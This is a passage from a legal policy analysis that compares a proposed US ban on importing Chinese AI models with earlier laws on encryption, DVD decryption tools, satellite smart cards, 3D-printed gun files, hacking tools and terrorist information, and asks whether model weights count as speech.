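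Foreign availability is a less straightforward parallel. It weakened the case for encryption controls, because a ban on American exports achieved little if customers could buy the same thing from another country. It is also a good argument against restricting the export of an American model when an equally capable Chinese one is free to download. But it does not count against Hawley's bill in the same way, because the availability of models in China is the reason the bill seeks to keep them out of the United States.

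The comparison fails because the two laws target transfers in opposite directions. The encryption rules were meant to keep American software away from foreigners, and people who sent or posted it risked prosecution. Hawley's bill would instead apply that risk to people who bring foreign models into the country.

France's old rules are a closer precedent for a law against running weights, because they required people to get permission to use encryption on their own computers. The French government concluded that the rules burdened lawful users more than they hindered criminals, and dropped them after about eight years.

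## What do DeCSS and the anti-circumvention statutes show?

DeCSS shows that a government can ban the supply of a program without making the program hard to get. Released in 1999, it decrypted DVDs so that people could copy the films on them. American law made it illegal to publish DeCSS but never made it a crime to keep a copy at home, and European laws on similar tools mostly don't punish private owners either. One American law does punish people for possessing devices that intercept communications, and a satellite TV company relied on that law when suing thousands of people who had bought smart-card equipment.

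### How DeCSS worked

Film studios began selling DVDs in 1997, once they could encrypt the films with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Licensed players held the secret keys that unscrambled the films. Licensed manufacturers had to keep the keys confidential and stop their players from passing films to a computer's hard drive. Nobody had licensed a player for Linux, a free operating system, so Linux users had no approved way to watch the DVDs they bought.

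In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed software DVD player and found its keys. Johansen used them to write DeCSS, a program that made unscrambled copies of DVD films that looked virtually identical to the originals. He posted it on his website. By the end of the year hundreds of sites were offering it, according to the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the main American ruling on the program.

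### Section 1201 bans supplying tools but not having them

Anti-circumvention laws forbid people to break the technical locks on copyrighted works or to supply tools that break them. The American version is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. The section, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, makes breaking a lock and supplying a tool separate violations.

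The rule on acts forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a work, for example by decrypting a DVD without the copyright owner's authority. The rule on tools forbids anyone to "manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide, or otherwise traffic in" them. A tool is covered if its maker designed it primarily to break access controls, if it has little other commercial use, or if someone markets it for that purpose. Congress also banned tools that defeat copy controls, which limit what people can do with a work they can already open. It did not ban the act of defeating a copy control, presumably because ordinary copyright law already deals with illegal copies.

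Section 1201 doesn't make it illegal to possess a circumvention tool. It does ban importing one, and downloading a tool from a foreign website might count as importing it, as it might under Hawley's bill. But a court would probably apply section 1201's ban only to importers who supply other people, because the phrase "or otherwise traffic in," which Hawley's bill lacks, suggests that Congress had them in mind.

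A person who breaks a digital lock at home can owe money to the copyright owner. If the owner doesn't try to prove its actual losses, a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act, so someone who decrypted 40 DVDs could owe between $8,000 and $100,000. The court can reduce or cancel the award if the person proves they had no reason to think they were breaking the law.

To send someone to prison under section 1204, prosecutors must also show that the accused acted willfully and "for purposes of commercial advantage or private financial gain". The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence, and ten years and $1 million for later offences. Someone who decrypts a DVD to watch it on a laptop has no such purpose. A person who swaps decrypted films with friends is less safe, because copyright law defines financial gain to include receiving other copyrighted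 works.

The DMCA's requirement of gain is its biggest difference from Hawley's bill, which would let a court imprison a hobbyist for a willful import even if they made nothing from it. If Congress added that requirement to the bill, a start-up that sold access to an imported Chinese model could still face prison, but a student who ran the same model for a class project almost certainly could not.

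### Corley and the ban on publishing

In January 2000, eight film studios sued three people in New York for posting DeCSS. Lawyers often call the trial court's decision *Universal v. Reimerdes*, after a defendant who settled. Only Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, kept fighting the case. He had posted the program with an article about it, and said that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture.

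Judge Lewis Kaplan first ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS. Corley complied but kept linking to other sites that had it, which he and his company called "electronic civil disobedience". After a trial, Kaplan banned the links as well. He worried that a broad ban would frighten people away from ordinary linking, so he required clear and convincing evidence that those responsible for a link knew the program was on the other site, knew it was illegal to offer, and linked to it to spread it. DeCSS was illegal to offer even if it was a step towards a DVD player for Linux, because it was a tool for decrypting CSS.

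The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld both bans in November 2001. It accepted that code can be speech, but compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and held that the government was regulating only what the program did. Whether the same reasoning applies to model weights is a separate constitutional question.

The judges agreed that the government could punish people who gained unauthorised access to films instead of people who published the program, but held that Congress did not have to choose the approach that restricted speech least. Kaplan had explained that publication mattered so much because everyone who received DeCSS could pass on perfect copies of the films and of the program itself. A book pirate, by contrast, once needed a printing press, and a copyright owner could trace illegal copies back to it.

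That argument also applies to open weights. But it supports acting before a file spreads, and DeCSS had already spread. Kaplan acknowledged this and hoped his decision would at least deter others and encourage respect for copyright.

### Bunner and the secret that got out

In December 1999 the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, sued Andrew Bunner and many others in California under a different law, arguing that DeCSS contained its trade secrets. Bunner had posted the program, which he had not written, because he thought Linux users would find it useful.

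A trial judge ordered Bunner to take DeCSS down. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that free speech did not prevent such an order if trade-secret law justified it, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether it did. In a brief for Bunner, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003) argued that many people with no connection to him had republished DeCSS around the world.

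The association dropped the case in January 2004, but the appeals court still threw out the order the next month. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), the court found a great deal of evidence that DeCSS was already "so widely distributed" when the association asked for the order that CSS might no longer have been a secret. *California appellate court rules DeCSS ban unlawful*, a legal summary, adds that the mass distribution mattered more than the original posting.

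The association had gone to court only about three months after DeCSS appeared. A developer whose weights leaked might have even less time before the weights stopped being secret, since people now share files much faster.

### Johansen's acquittals

Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen under a criminal law against breaking into data a person has no right to access. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003 (PBS, 2003). The court reasoned that someone who buys a DVD is entitled to access the film on it, even with a player the studios have not approved. An appeals court acquitted him again that December, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

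The Second Circuit had taken the opposite view of DVD buyers. It held that the DMCA protects only people who have the copyright owner's permission to decrypt a disc, not everyone allowed to watch the film. A person who bought a DVD and used DeCSS to watch it on Linux might therefore have owed damages in New York but committed no crime in Oslo. Rules on AI models could differ between countries in the same way.

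### The 2007 key and what became of DeCSS

In early 2007 hackers published a key that helped unlock films on HD DVD, a high-definition disc. The key was a number, which programmers write with 32 characters. The organization that licensed the encryption sent legal demands to websites that displayed the number. On May 1 the news site Digg began deleting posts that contained it, and its users responded by filling the site with more of them. That night Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, said the site would stop deleting the posts. People printed the number on T-shirts and put it in songs, and it soon appeared on hundreds of thousands of web pages.

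The licensing body isn't known to have sued anyone for having the number, which would have been absurd because anyone who had read the news might have a copy. It could still change the key on new discs, and did, but hackers defeated the new version within weeks.

The studios could not do even that for DVDs, because millions of players already relied on CSS. DeCSS stayed online, and other people wrote shorter and better programs to unscramble DVDs. In 2001 two programmers at MIT wrote one in 472 characters. VideoLAN, a volunteer project based in France, still gives away a code library that lets its popular video player open encrypted DVDs.

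The law worked better against American businesses. 321 Studios sold a popular DVD-copying program until a federal judge ordered it to stop in February 2004, and it closed that August. So the ban on tools kept an easy commercial program off the American market but did little to stop people willing to look for a free one. The studios had feared that DeCSS would destroy the DVD market, but sales kept growing for several years after it appeared, though they might have grown faster without it.

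### Green v. Department of Justice

Section 1201 has exceptions for encryption research, security testing, and some other activities. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also exempt groups of users if the ban on breaking locks would keep them from lawfully using copyrighted works. Past exemptions have covered filmmakers who need short clips and owners who want to repair their cars.

Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an inventor, argued that the whole anti-circumvention scheme violated free speech. Green wanted to look for security flaws and publish a book about his methods. Huang wanted to sell a device that could save and edit protected video streams. Green got much of what he needed without winning the case, because the Librarian of Congress exempted his research in 2018 and a court found that his book would not count as an illegal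 tool. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Huang would probably lose because his device would defeat nearly every system that protects streamed video.

The two men then dropped their claims about their own projects and asked the court to strike down the law for everyone. In the latest ruling, *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Pillard (2024) wrote for a unanimous court and rejected that request. She compared breaking a digital lock to trespassing and called the banned tools "digital lock picks". Much of what section 1201 forbids, such as breaking into a music service to listen for free, has little to do with expression. The ruling still lets people challenge the law over a particular use.

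Pillard also points out that the Librarian's exemptions cover people who break locks but not people who supply the tools. A car owner may therefore be allowed to unlock the software in an engine, while nobody is allowed to sell them a tool for doing so. Congress could create a similar problem if it exempted AI researchers from a possession offence but still barred websites from giving them the weights. The exemption would mainly help researchers who already had a copy or could make one themselves.

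### DirecTV and the buyers of smart-card equipment

The satellite company DirecTV gave its customers smart cards, plastic cards with a chip that unscrambled the channels they paid for. Pirates reprogrammed the cards to get channels for free. DirecTV first sued people who sold equipment for doing this, then sued the people who bought it.

DirecTV raided the sellers, took their customer lists and wrote to the people on them. It sent more than 170,000 demand letters and filed more than 24,000 federal lawsuits, according to EFF's *Satellite TV Giant Will No Longer Prosecute Users for Mere Possession*. The number of defendants was comparable to that in the record industry's campaign against people who shared music online.

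Smart-card equipment also has lawful uses, such as controlling who can log in to a company's computers. A customer list did not show whether a buyer was a pirate or an engineer who needed a card programmer for that purpose. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *DirecTV fishes for pirates, catches innocents* reported that DirecTV pursued buyers without investigating why they had bought the equipment, and told them to pay about $3,500 to settle. According to the EFF (2004), they had to choose between paying for a lawyer and paying the settlement. An innocent person could sensibly settle to save money.

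DirecTV based many of these claims on a possession offence. Section 2512 of the federal criminal code, part of the Wiretap Act, makes it a crime to possess a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The device must also have travelled through the mail or across state or national borders, as most electronics have. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Rights of Action and the Wiretap Act*. Only the government can prosecute, but DirecTV argued that section 2520, also part of the Act, let it sue anyone who committed the offence.

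Trial courts disagreed about this until June 15, 2004, when the Eleventh Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide the question. It held in *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Treworgy* that the company could not sue Mike Treworgy merely for possessing such devices. Section 2520 gives a claim to people whose communications someone has intercepted, disclosed or intentionally used, and a person can possess a device without doing any of those things. Possession remained a crime, so a prosecutor could still have charged him.

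Preston (2006) surveyed the dispute and found that most courts had reached the same conclusion. DirecTV could still sue actual pirates. In *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Bennett* (2006), the Fifth Circuit revived the company's claim against a man who had pirated its signal.

The day before the *Treworgy* ruling, the EFF and a Stanford law clinic announced an agreement with DirecTV. Ito (2004), in *EFF and Stanford Law School to the rescue against DirecTV*, quotes its terms. The company promised not to pursue people solely for buying general-purpose card readers and programmers, and to sue only those it suspected of piracy. It would still investigate buyers of "unloopers" and "bootloaders", devices often designed mainly for satellite piracy.

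Section 2512 had a similar distinction in the words "primarily useful", but that did not stop DirecTV from demanding money from owners of ordinary equipment. A careful definition protects people at trial, but most people who received a letter would never have reached trial. If a law against possessing certain models let private companies sue, they could make similar demands using a website's download records instead of customer lists. Hawley's bill does not create this risk, because it leaves civil penalties for illegal imports to the government.

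### European and British rules

The European Union's copyright directive of 2001 requires member states to act against possession of lock-breaking tools only when it is "for commercial purposes". Its preamble leaves them free to ban private possession as well. Similarly, under British law a person commits an offence by possessing such a tool in the course of a business, or by importing one "otherwise than for his private and domestic use".

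| Law | Using the tool | Supplying the tool | Having it at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 1201 | Damages for breaking an access lock; prison only if willful and for gain | Damages; prison only if willful and for gain | Not covered |
| US, Wiretap Act | Up to five years for illegal interception | Up to five years | Up to five years, if the owner knew or had reason to know what the device was for |
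| EU copyright directive | Countries must provide a remedy if the user knew or should have known | Countries must provide a remedy | Each country may decide |
| UK, locks on copyrighted works | The copyright owner can sue | Up to two years | Not an offence |
| UK, pay-TV decoders | A fine for dishonestly avoiding the charge | Up to ten years | Not an offence |

A legislature can punish users far less severely than sellers. Under British pay-TV law, a viewer who dishonestly watches a channel without paying can only be fined, while someone who sells the decoders can go to prison for up to ten years. British law also has an exception for private imports, and Congress could easily add a similar one to Hawley's bill. An American could then download DeepSeek for use at home, but a company that imported the model for its business would still break the law.

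### Why lawmakers left private owners alone

Lawmakers seldom recorded why they left private possession out, so any explanation is partly inference. One likely reason is that a tool on someone's computer costs the copyright owner nothing. As the Second Circuit observed, even a person who uses DeCSS to play a film must first buy the disc. The studio loses money when that person copies the film and sends it to others, and it can already sue for that under copyright law.

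Congress also worried about lawful users. It created the Librarian's exemptions because an absolute ban might have shut people out of works they were entitled to use, and it allowed encryption researchers to make tools for their own work. If Congress had made it an offence to possess circumvention tools, it would have needed another set of exceptions, for everyone from librarians to people repairing their own cars.

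The Wiretap Act addresses a different problem. The victim of a microphone hidden in a bedroom may never find out about it, so the police may have no complaint to investigate. Surveillance equipment designed to be hidden also has few innocent uses in private hands. Both facts make it more reasonable to punish possession before anyone has used the device.

By that standard, the UK's offence on image generators is more like the Wiretap Act than the DMCA. An abuser can use such a model in private to make images of a child who knows nothing about it, and a model adapted for that purpose has hardly any lawful use. Hawley's bill is much harder to justify this way. A person who runs Kimi K3 at home to translate letters harms nobody, and the bill's supporters worry about the effects of very large numbers of people doing the same.

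### How far is a model like a lock pick?

An ordinary AI model would not count as a lock-breaking tool under section 1201. Kimi K3 could probably write a program to decrypt DVDs, but Moonshot did not design it primarily for that, it has many other commercial uses, and nobody markets it as a way to copy films. A judge could ban DeCSS without taking much else away from its users because it had only one function. Banning Kimi K3 because it can write a program like DeCSS would also take away its help with homework, translation and writing most other kinds of software.

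Models altered to remove their safeguards are somewhat closer to DeCSS. They produce answers that the original would refuse, much as DeCSS opened files that a licensed player kept closed. But people also remove safeguards for lawful reasons. Section 1201 would rarely apply in any case, because safeguards limit a model's answers and seldom control access to a copyrighted work. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress turned down an exemption for researchers who test AI systems for bias and other harms, after the Copyright Office concluded that most of the obstacles they faced did not come from section 1201.

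The section might matter more if a company put an encrypted model on people's phones and someone broke the encryption to copy the weights. Even then, the company would have to show that copyright protects the weights, which is uncertain.

Kimi K3's files are also more than three billion times larger than the 472-character DVD program, and few websites can afford to distribute them free on a large scale. Pressure on those sites might slow the spread of the largest models more than it slowed DeCSS. It would be much less effective against a small image model adapted to produce abuse material, which fits on a memory stick.

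## Where else is possessing a file or tool a crime?

Several countries punish people for having digital material because of what it could help someone do. The main examples are files for 3D-printed guns, hacking tools and information useful to terrorists. Nearly all of these offences either cover material with few lawful uses or require a link between the accused and another crime. None makes it a crime simply to have a general-purpose tool.

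### Files for 3D-printed guns

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, usually in layers of plastic. With a cheap printer and the right file, a person can make many gun parts at home, without a background check or serial number. Because anyone can copy the file and print it in private, some legislatures punish people before they print anything.

New South Wales, Australia, has one of the harshest of these laws. Section 51F of its 1996 firearms law, *Possession of Digital Blueprints for Manufacture of Firearms*, makes it a crime to possess a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine, which cuts parts out of solid material. The state added the offence through the *Firearms and Weapons Prohibition Legislation Amendment Act 2015*, which also created a similar offence for other prohibited weapons. The maximum sentence is 14 years, the same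 as for illegally possessing a pistol. Prosecutors don't have to show that the accused owned a printer or planned to make a gun.

When the bill was before parliament, the state's justice minister, Troy Grant, said it was aimed at criminals who thought they could steal, modify or make firearms, according to Computerworld. The wording also covers a curious teenager who downloads a pistol design and never prints it. People with a licence to make the gun are exempt, and there are defences for innocent possession, public benefit and approved research. Possession includes control of a file on someone else's computer, even one abroad, such as a foreign cloud server. A comparison of the two states' laws by South Australia Police (2023) shows that Tasmania defines possession in much the same way.

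However, Tasmania Police's *Digital blueprints of firearms and firearm parts* (2024) explains that the state's offence covers a file only if it is for making a gun, gun part or silencer on one of these machines. It does not cover a digital drawing that a gunsmith would follow by hand. South Australia brought in a possession offence on February 19, 2026, according to South Australia Police's *New Legislation 3D Digital Blueprints for Firearms*.

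Police have used the New South Wales law. In *Man charged by NSW JCTT for possessing plans for firearms* (2021), the Australian Federal Police announced a charge against a 26-year-old man from the city of Orange, who allegedly had a blueprint on his phone. Counter-terrorism officers found it during a search while investigating something more serious, the import of gun parts by an alleged supporter of violent extremism. They did not start with a list of people who had downloaded the file. One case can't establish a pattern, but a law against possessing model weights might work the same way, as an extra charge against people the police already suspect.

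Canada has a similar offence but ties it to a criminal purpose. Section 102.1 of its *Criminal Code* (1985), which Parliament added in 2023, makes it a crime to possess or access computer data for printing or milling a gun "for the purpose of manufacturing or trafficking" one illegally. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. The wording is clumsy, and a prosecutor could argue that the quoted words describe what the data can do, not what the accused meant to do with it. That reading would make the Canadian law nearly as broad as the Australian one. But a witness told a parliamentary committee that the offence was "possession for the purpose of trafficking", according to openparliament.ca, and a court would probably agree that the accused's own purpose matters. Distributing the data is a separate offence, which requires knowing that someone intends to use it illegally.

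### Distribution and possession in the American states

American legislators have argued about whether to punish people who share gun files, people who keep them, or neither. Colorado's 2026 law bans making guns and certain parts with a 3D printer, but does not punish sharing or keeping the files. The Firearm Blog's *Colorado Governor Signs Ban on 3D-Printed Firearms Into Law* reports that legislators removed a ban on distributing the files after Governor Jared Polis signalled that he would veto it. Everytown, a gun-control group, reports that campaigners still want the state to regulate distribution and possession of the files.

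New Jersey made it a crime to possess gun files in January 2026. It already restricted their distribution, and in February a federal appeals court ruled for the state in a free-speech challenge by the company Defense Distributed. The possession law is probably much narrower than the one in New South Wales, although States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* makes it sound similar by describing it as a ban on possession by anyone without a licence.

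An October 2024 version of New Jersey's bill would have punished possession of files for making guns with three to five years in prison, and BillTrack50's (2024) summary of it mentions no criminal intent. By June 2025, the Senate Law and Public Safety Committee's *Statement to Senate, No. 3894* (2025) described the offence as knowingly possessing the files with intent to make a gun or gun part, punishable by up to 18 months in prison. In December, the Senate substituted the Assembly's bill for its own, according to BillTrack50. The Senate normally does this only when two bills are identical, so the intent requirement very likely survived. The governor approved the Assembly's bill on January 12, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *A 4975* (2024).

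New York's 2026 budget law covers both distribution and possession. EFF's *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) reports that legislators reduced the file offences from felonies to class A misdemeanors, which carry less than a year in jail. They also added an exception for people who share a file while reasonably believing that the recipient won't print it illegally. EFF points out that the exception does not clearly apply to possessing a file with intent to share it. A journalist might be allowed to send a file to a colleague but not to have it beforehand.

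The case for any of these laws depends on how much harm the files cause, and the usual figures don't measure that separately. States Newsroom reports that American police recovered about 92,700 suspected home-made guns from 2017 to 2023, which officials linked to 1,692 homicide-related offences. But that total includes guns assembled from kits, and EFF says that people who commit gun violence nearly always use commercial firearms. Even so, a gun file is much more closely connected to a weapon than a general AI model is to any particular crime.

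### Hacking tools and the Budapest Convention

Security staff and criminals often use the same software. A program that checks a network for weak points can help the network's owner fix them or help an attacker find a way in. Laws on hacking tools therefore raise the dual-use problem more directly than laws on gun files do.

The main treaty is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention. Article 6 requires member countries to criminalise making, selling, obtaining or distributing a tool "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime. The person must act intentionally, without right, and with the intent that someone use the tool for such a crime. Possession is an offence if the person has the same intent, though a country may also require a minimum number of tools. The article does not impose criminal liability for authorised testing or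 protecting a computer. Countries may opt out of most of the article, including the possession offence.

The treaty's drafters considered this a compromise. They predicted in their explanatory report that the words "designed or adapted" and "primarily" would usually be enough to exclude dual-use tools. The intent requirement protects a security tester who has a program written for criminals.

Britain limits the offence by the person's intent rather than by the type of tool. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to obtain "any article" with the intention of using it to break into or damage a computer system. An article includes any program or data, whatever its maker designed it for. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 to help them break into a company's network therefore commits an offence even if they never type a prompt, while someone who downloads the same file for homework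 does not. The maximum sentence is two years.

Section 3A applies to obtaining a tool but not to keeping one. If a student downloads a network scanner for a course and decides a year later to attack someone with it, the download is still lawful. Prosecutors would have to wait until the student attempted the attack or did something else illegal.

People who supply tools have less protection, because they commit an offence if they believe that the article is "likely to be used" for computer crime. A researcher who publishes a program showing how to exploit a security flaw knows that some people who download it may be criminals. It isn't obvious whether "likely" means that most users will misuse the program or that somebody probably will. On the second reading, almost any popular security tool would be risky to publish, and so would the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws.

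### The German ruling

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, which took effect in August 2007, punishes people who prepare a computer crime by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit one. The government said it wanted to reach hacking tools that people could download almost anonymously. In *Stellungnahme*, submitted as evidence to the German parliament, the legal expert Stuckenberg warned that people can commit these crimes even with harmless everyday programs, so the law must not cover a program merely because it could be used for a crime.

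Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a company that tested clients' security by trying to break in, sometimes with malicious software from hacker forums. Another, a computer science professor in Berlin, gave his students programs such as nmap, which shows what is running on a network, and knew that a few students had misused them. The third used nmap on his own Linux computer.

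In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court declined to hear the complaints because section 202c, properly read, did not apply to any of the three. Relying on several dictionaries, it read "purpose" as what someone wants to achieve, not what a thing can do. The section therefore covers a program only if somebody developed or modified it intending to use it for computer crime. There must also be outward signs of that intention, for example in the program's design or in advertising aimed at criminals. Nmap did not meet this test, so neither the professor nor the Linux user was at risk.

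The security company's malicious software probably did qualify. The court held that the company's staff could still obtain it and share it internally, because clients had agreed to the tests and no crime was in preparation. This held even if other people on the same forum had bad intentions. The judges suggested keeping records of each client's permission.

The court said, however, that posting malicious software openly online can be enough under section 202c, even if the person who posts it has only lawful plans. Under the usual reading of the section, that person needs only to foresee that someone may use the program for crime and to accept that possibility.

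A model like Kimi K3 would fall outside section 202c on this reading, however well it writes attack code, because Moonshot did not develop it for that purpose. A model retrained to break into computers and advertised to criminals would probably fall within the section. A security company could still use that model to test its clients' defences, but it would be taking a serious risk if it put the weights on Hugging Face.

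### The effect on security researchers

The court's interpretation came almost two years after the law, and some people acted before then. In July 2007 the lead developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, took it offline because of section 202c. In 2008 the editor of the computer magazine *iX* reported himself to prosecutors for distributing security tools on a disc, and they declined to open a case.

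The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that the law had caused great uncertainty among companies, researchers and employees. It argued that a program's purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses it. It added that criminals could still get the tools from abroad, while defending computers had become harder. The club had an interest in the outcome, but Germany's main association of computer scientists also told the court that the law went too far.

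The ruling did not remove all the doubt. In January 2013 a draft text for a Bundestag inquiry still referred to uncertainty in security companies and universities, and recommended that a review of the offences consider the search for security flaws. Nobody seems to have measured how much research German scientists abandoned, but the episode suggests that a possession law can discourage lawful work without any convictions, and that a favourable court ruling may come too late for people who have already given up that work.

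### Information useful to terrorists

Section 58 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* is much broader. It criminalises collecting or possessing information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, and prosecutors do not have to prove any terrorist purpose. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to people who only view the material online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 years to 15.

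The courts have narrowed section 58, which could cover a street map if read literally. In *K v Regina* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a document must be likely to give practical assistance, so propaganda that merely encourages terrorism is not enough. The House of Lords added in 2009 that the accused must know they have the document and what kind of information it contains. In *R v AY* (2010), the Court of Appeal summed up the test as practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person".

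The main protection is the defence of reasonable excuse. In *K*, the court had treated any non-terrorist purpose as an excuse. The House of Lords rejected this because it would have given a good defence to a burglar who had the plans of the Home Secretary's security system. The excuse must be objectively reasonable, and Mental Health Law Online's *R v G; R v J* (2009) reports that a prisoner's wish to "wind up" prison officers did not qualify. In *AY*, a man said he had collected explosives manuals to help Somalis defend themselves, and prosecutors wanted to stop the jury from considering this defence. The court refused, and said that the jury should nearly always decide whether an excuse is reasonable. It gave a research student and a bomb-disposal expert as examples of people who could rely on their purpose.

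Section 58 requires the accused to "prove" a reasonable excuse, but under another section they need only produce enough evidence to raise it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Since 2019 the Act has named journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses. Prosecutions also need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

Despite these protections, Pa Monde Jobe was convicted after police arrested him in Birmingham in 2006 with files that included an al-Qaeda training manual. He said that he had been researching military training in Gambia. He pleaded guilty, withdrew the plea when *K* seemed to strengthen his defence, and pleaded guilty again after a House of Lords ruling seemed to weaken it. In *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint that the law was too vague, and called the excuse defence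 "an entirely fair balance". It said that not knowing what counts as an excuse is different from not knowing whether a jury will accept one. That is a fair legal distinction, but someone deciding whether to keep a file still can't be sure that a jury would accept their excuse.

Kimi K3 would probably fall outside section 58 because it is of general use, even if it can explain how explosives work. A model trained on bomb-making manuals would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether its weights "contain" instructions that appear only when a user asks for them. The user who asks faces more legal risk than the owner of the file, because saving the answer makes a record, and reading it on a hosted service may count as accessing one online.

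Section 57 of the same Act covers possession of any article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. The article can be ordinary, and courts have accepted that it can be a computer file. An unmodified copy of Kimi K3 might therefore qualify if police found it alongside a plan for an attack in which the owner meant to use it.

### The offences compared

| Offence | Object and conduct | Mental element | Main defences or exceptions | Maximum prison term |
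|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, section 51F | Possessing a gun file for a 3D printer or milling machine | No criminal purpose required | Licence, police work, innocent possession, public benefit, approved research | 14 years |
| Canada, section 102.1 | Possessing or accessing similar gun data | Probably a purpose of illegally making or trafficking guns | Legal authority | 10 years |
| New Jersey, 2026 law | Possessing similar gun files | Knowledge and, very likely, intent to make a gun or part | Licensed or registered gun makers | 18 months |
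| UK, Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining any article | Intent that it be used for computer crime; for suppliers, belief that this is likely | None listed | 2 years |
| Germany, section 202c | Making, obtaining or supplying programs whose purpose is computer crime | Foreseeing and accepting such a crime | Authorised testing is outside the offence | 2 years (1 year when enacted) |
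| UK, Terrorism Act, section 57 | Possessing any article | Circumstances suggest a terrorist purpose | No such purpose | 15 years |
| UK, Terrorism Act, section 58 | Collecting, possessing or viewing information of practical use to terrorists | Knowledge of the material and its nature | Reasonable excuse, including journalism and academic research | 15 years |
| US, S. 321 (proposed) | Importing AI technology or intellectual property from China | Willfulness | None for research or private use | 20 years |
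| UK, section 46A (probably not yet in force) | Making, possessing or supplying a thing made or adapted to create child abuse images | Prosecution need not prove knowledge of what the thing was for | Ignorance, unsolicited receipt, dealing with crime, some official work | 5 years |

### Safeguards and general-purpose tools

Laws against possessing ordinary objects usually require the prosecution to show some connection to a crime. British law allows a person to obtain any program unless they intend to use it to attack a computer. Laws that don't require a criminal purpose, such as the one in New South Wales, usually cover only material with few innocent uses and provide defences for people who need it for their work. Many laws also protect research or security testing, in ways that range from a named defence to a narrow definition of the offence.

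S. 321 has neither kind of limit, since it covers ordinary models and doesn't require any plan to do harm with them. The UK's image-generator offence fits the usual pattern much better because it covers such a narrow class of tools, although it makes the accused prove ignorance.

Section 57 comes closest to punishing possession of a general-purpose tool, since it can apply to an unmodified model on a laptop. Section 3A covers an equally wide range of tools, but it applies only when someone makes, obtains or supplies one. Both depend on evidence about the person, such as messages or plans, because someone who used the model for homework would have an identical file.

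## Would a ban on possessing or running weights survive a constitutional challenge?

A US ban on models built to make child abuse images would probably survive if legislators drafted it carefully. Whether a ban on every Chinese model would survive is harder to predict, and Hawley's bill would almost certainly fail where it covers books and research papers. No American court is known to have ruled on a law against possessing or running weights, so these predictions draw on cases about computer code, foreign propaganda, obscene films and TikTok.

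### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Judges first ask whether the amendment covers what the law restricts. If it doesn't, the government needs only a rational reason for the law, and it nearly always has one. If it does, they usually apply intermediate or strict scrutiny, and the law may still pass.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mostly fall outside the First Amendment because people use them to make computers do things. He compares the source code for a toy model, which a programmer can follow quickly, with the model's weights, which mean nothing even to an expert who reads them. Researchers can learn from weights by analysing them with software, but he doesn't think this makes them speech. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's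 example of a new padlock. Handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree that weights are mainly functional and conclude that passing them on is conduct. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

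The main opposing argument comes from Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He treats the weights of a language model as data that represent a huge collection of human writing. Developers choose that writing carefully, much as an editor chooses the contents of an anthology. Their choices affect the model's output, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He points out that people can't read the etchings on a CD any more than they can read weights, yet the First Amendment protects the music. He limits his argument to language models, excluding models of things like protein folding.

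Paradis is right that unreadable numbers can be speech. But a language model answers questions its developer never thought about, while a CD plays back a particular work that someone wanted others to hear. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with two other law professors, points out that ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of a beetle called the western corn rootworm, although OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about it.

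The argument from editorial choice is also weakest for the models that Hawley wants to ban. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, could not object that a US law burdened its choices. An American who had fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K3 could at least argue that the law burdened their own choices, but someone who had only downloaded the model would have to rely on a different right.

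### The ruling on gun files

The most relevant decision on code is about 3D-printed guns. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to send digital files for printing a gun to anyone without a gun-making licence. The company Defense Distributed argued that its files were speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026), writing for a unanimous Third Circuit (the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware), held that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

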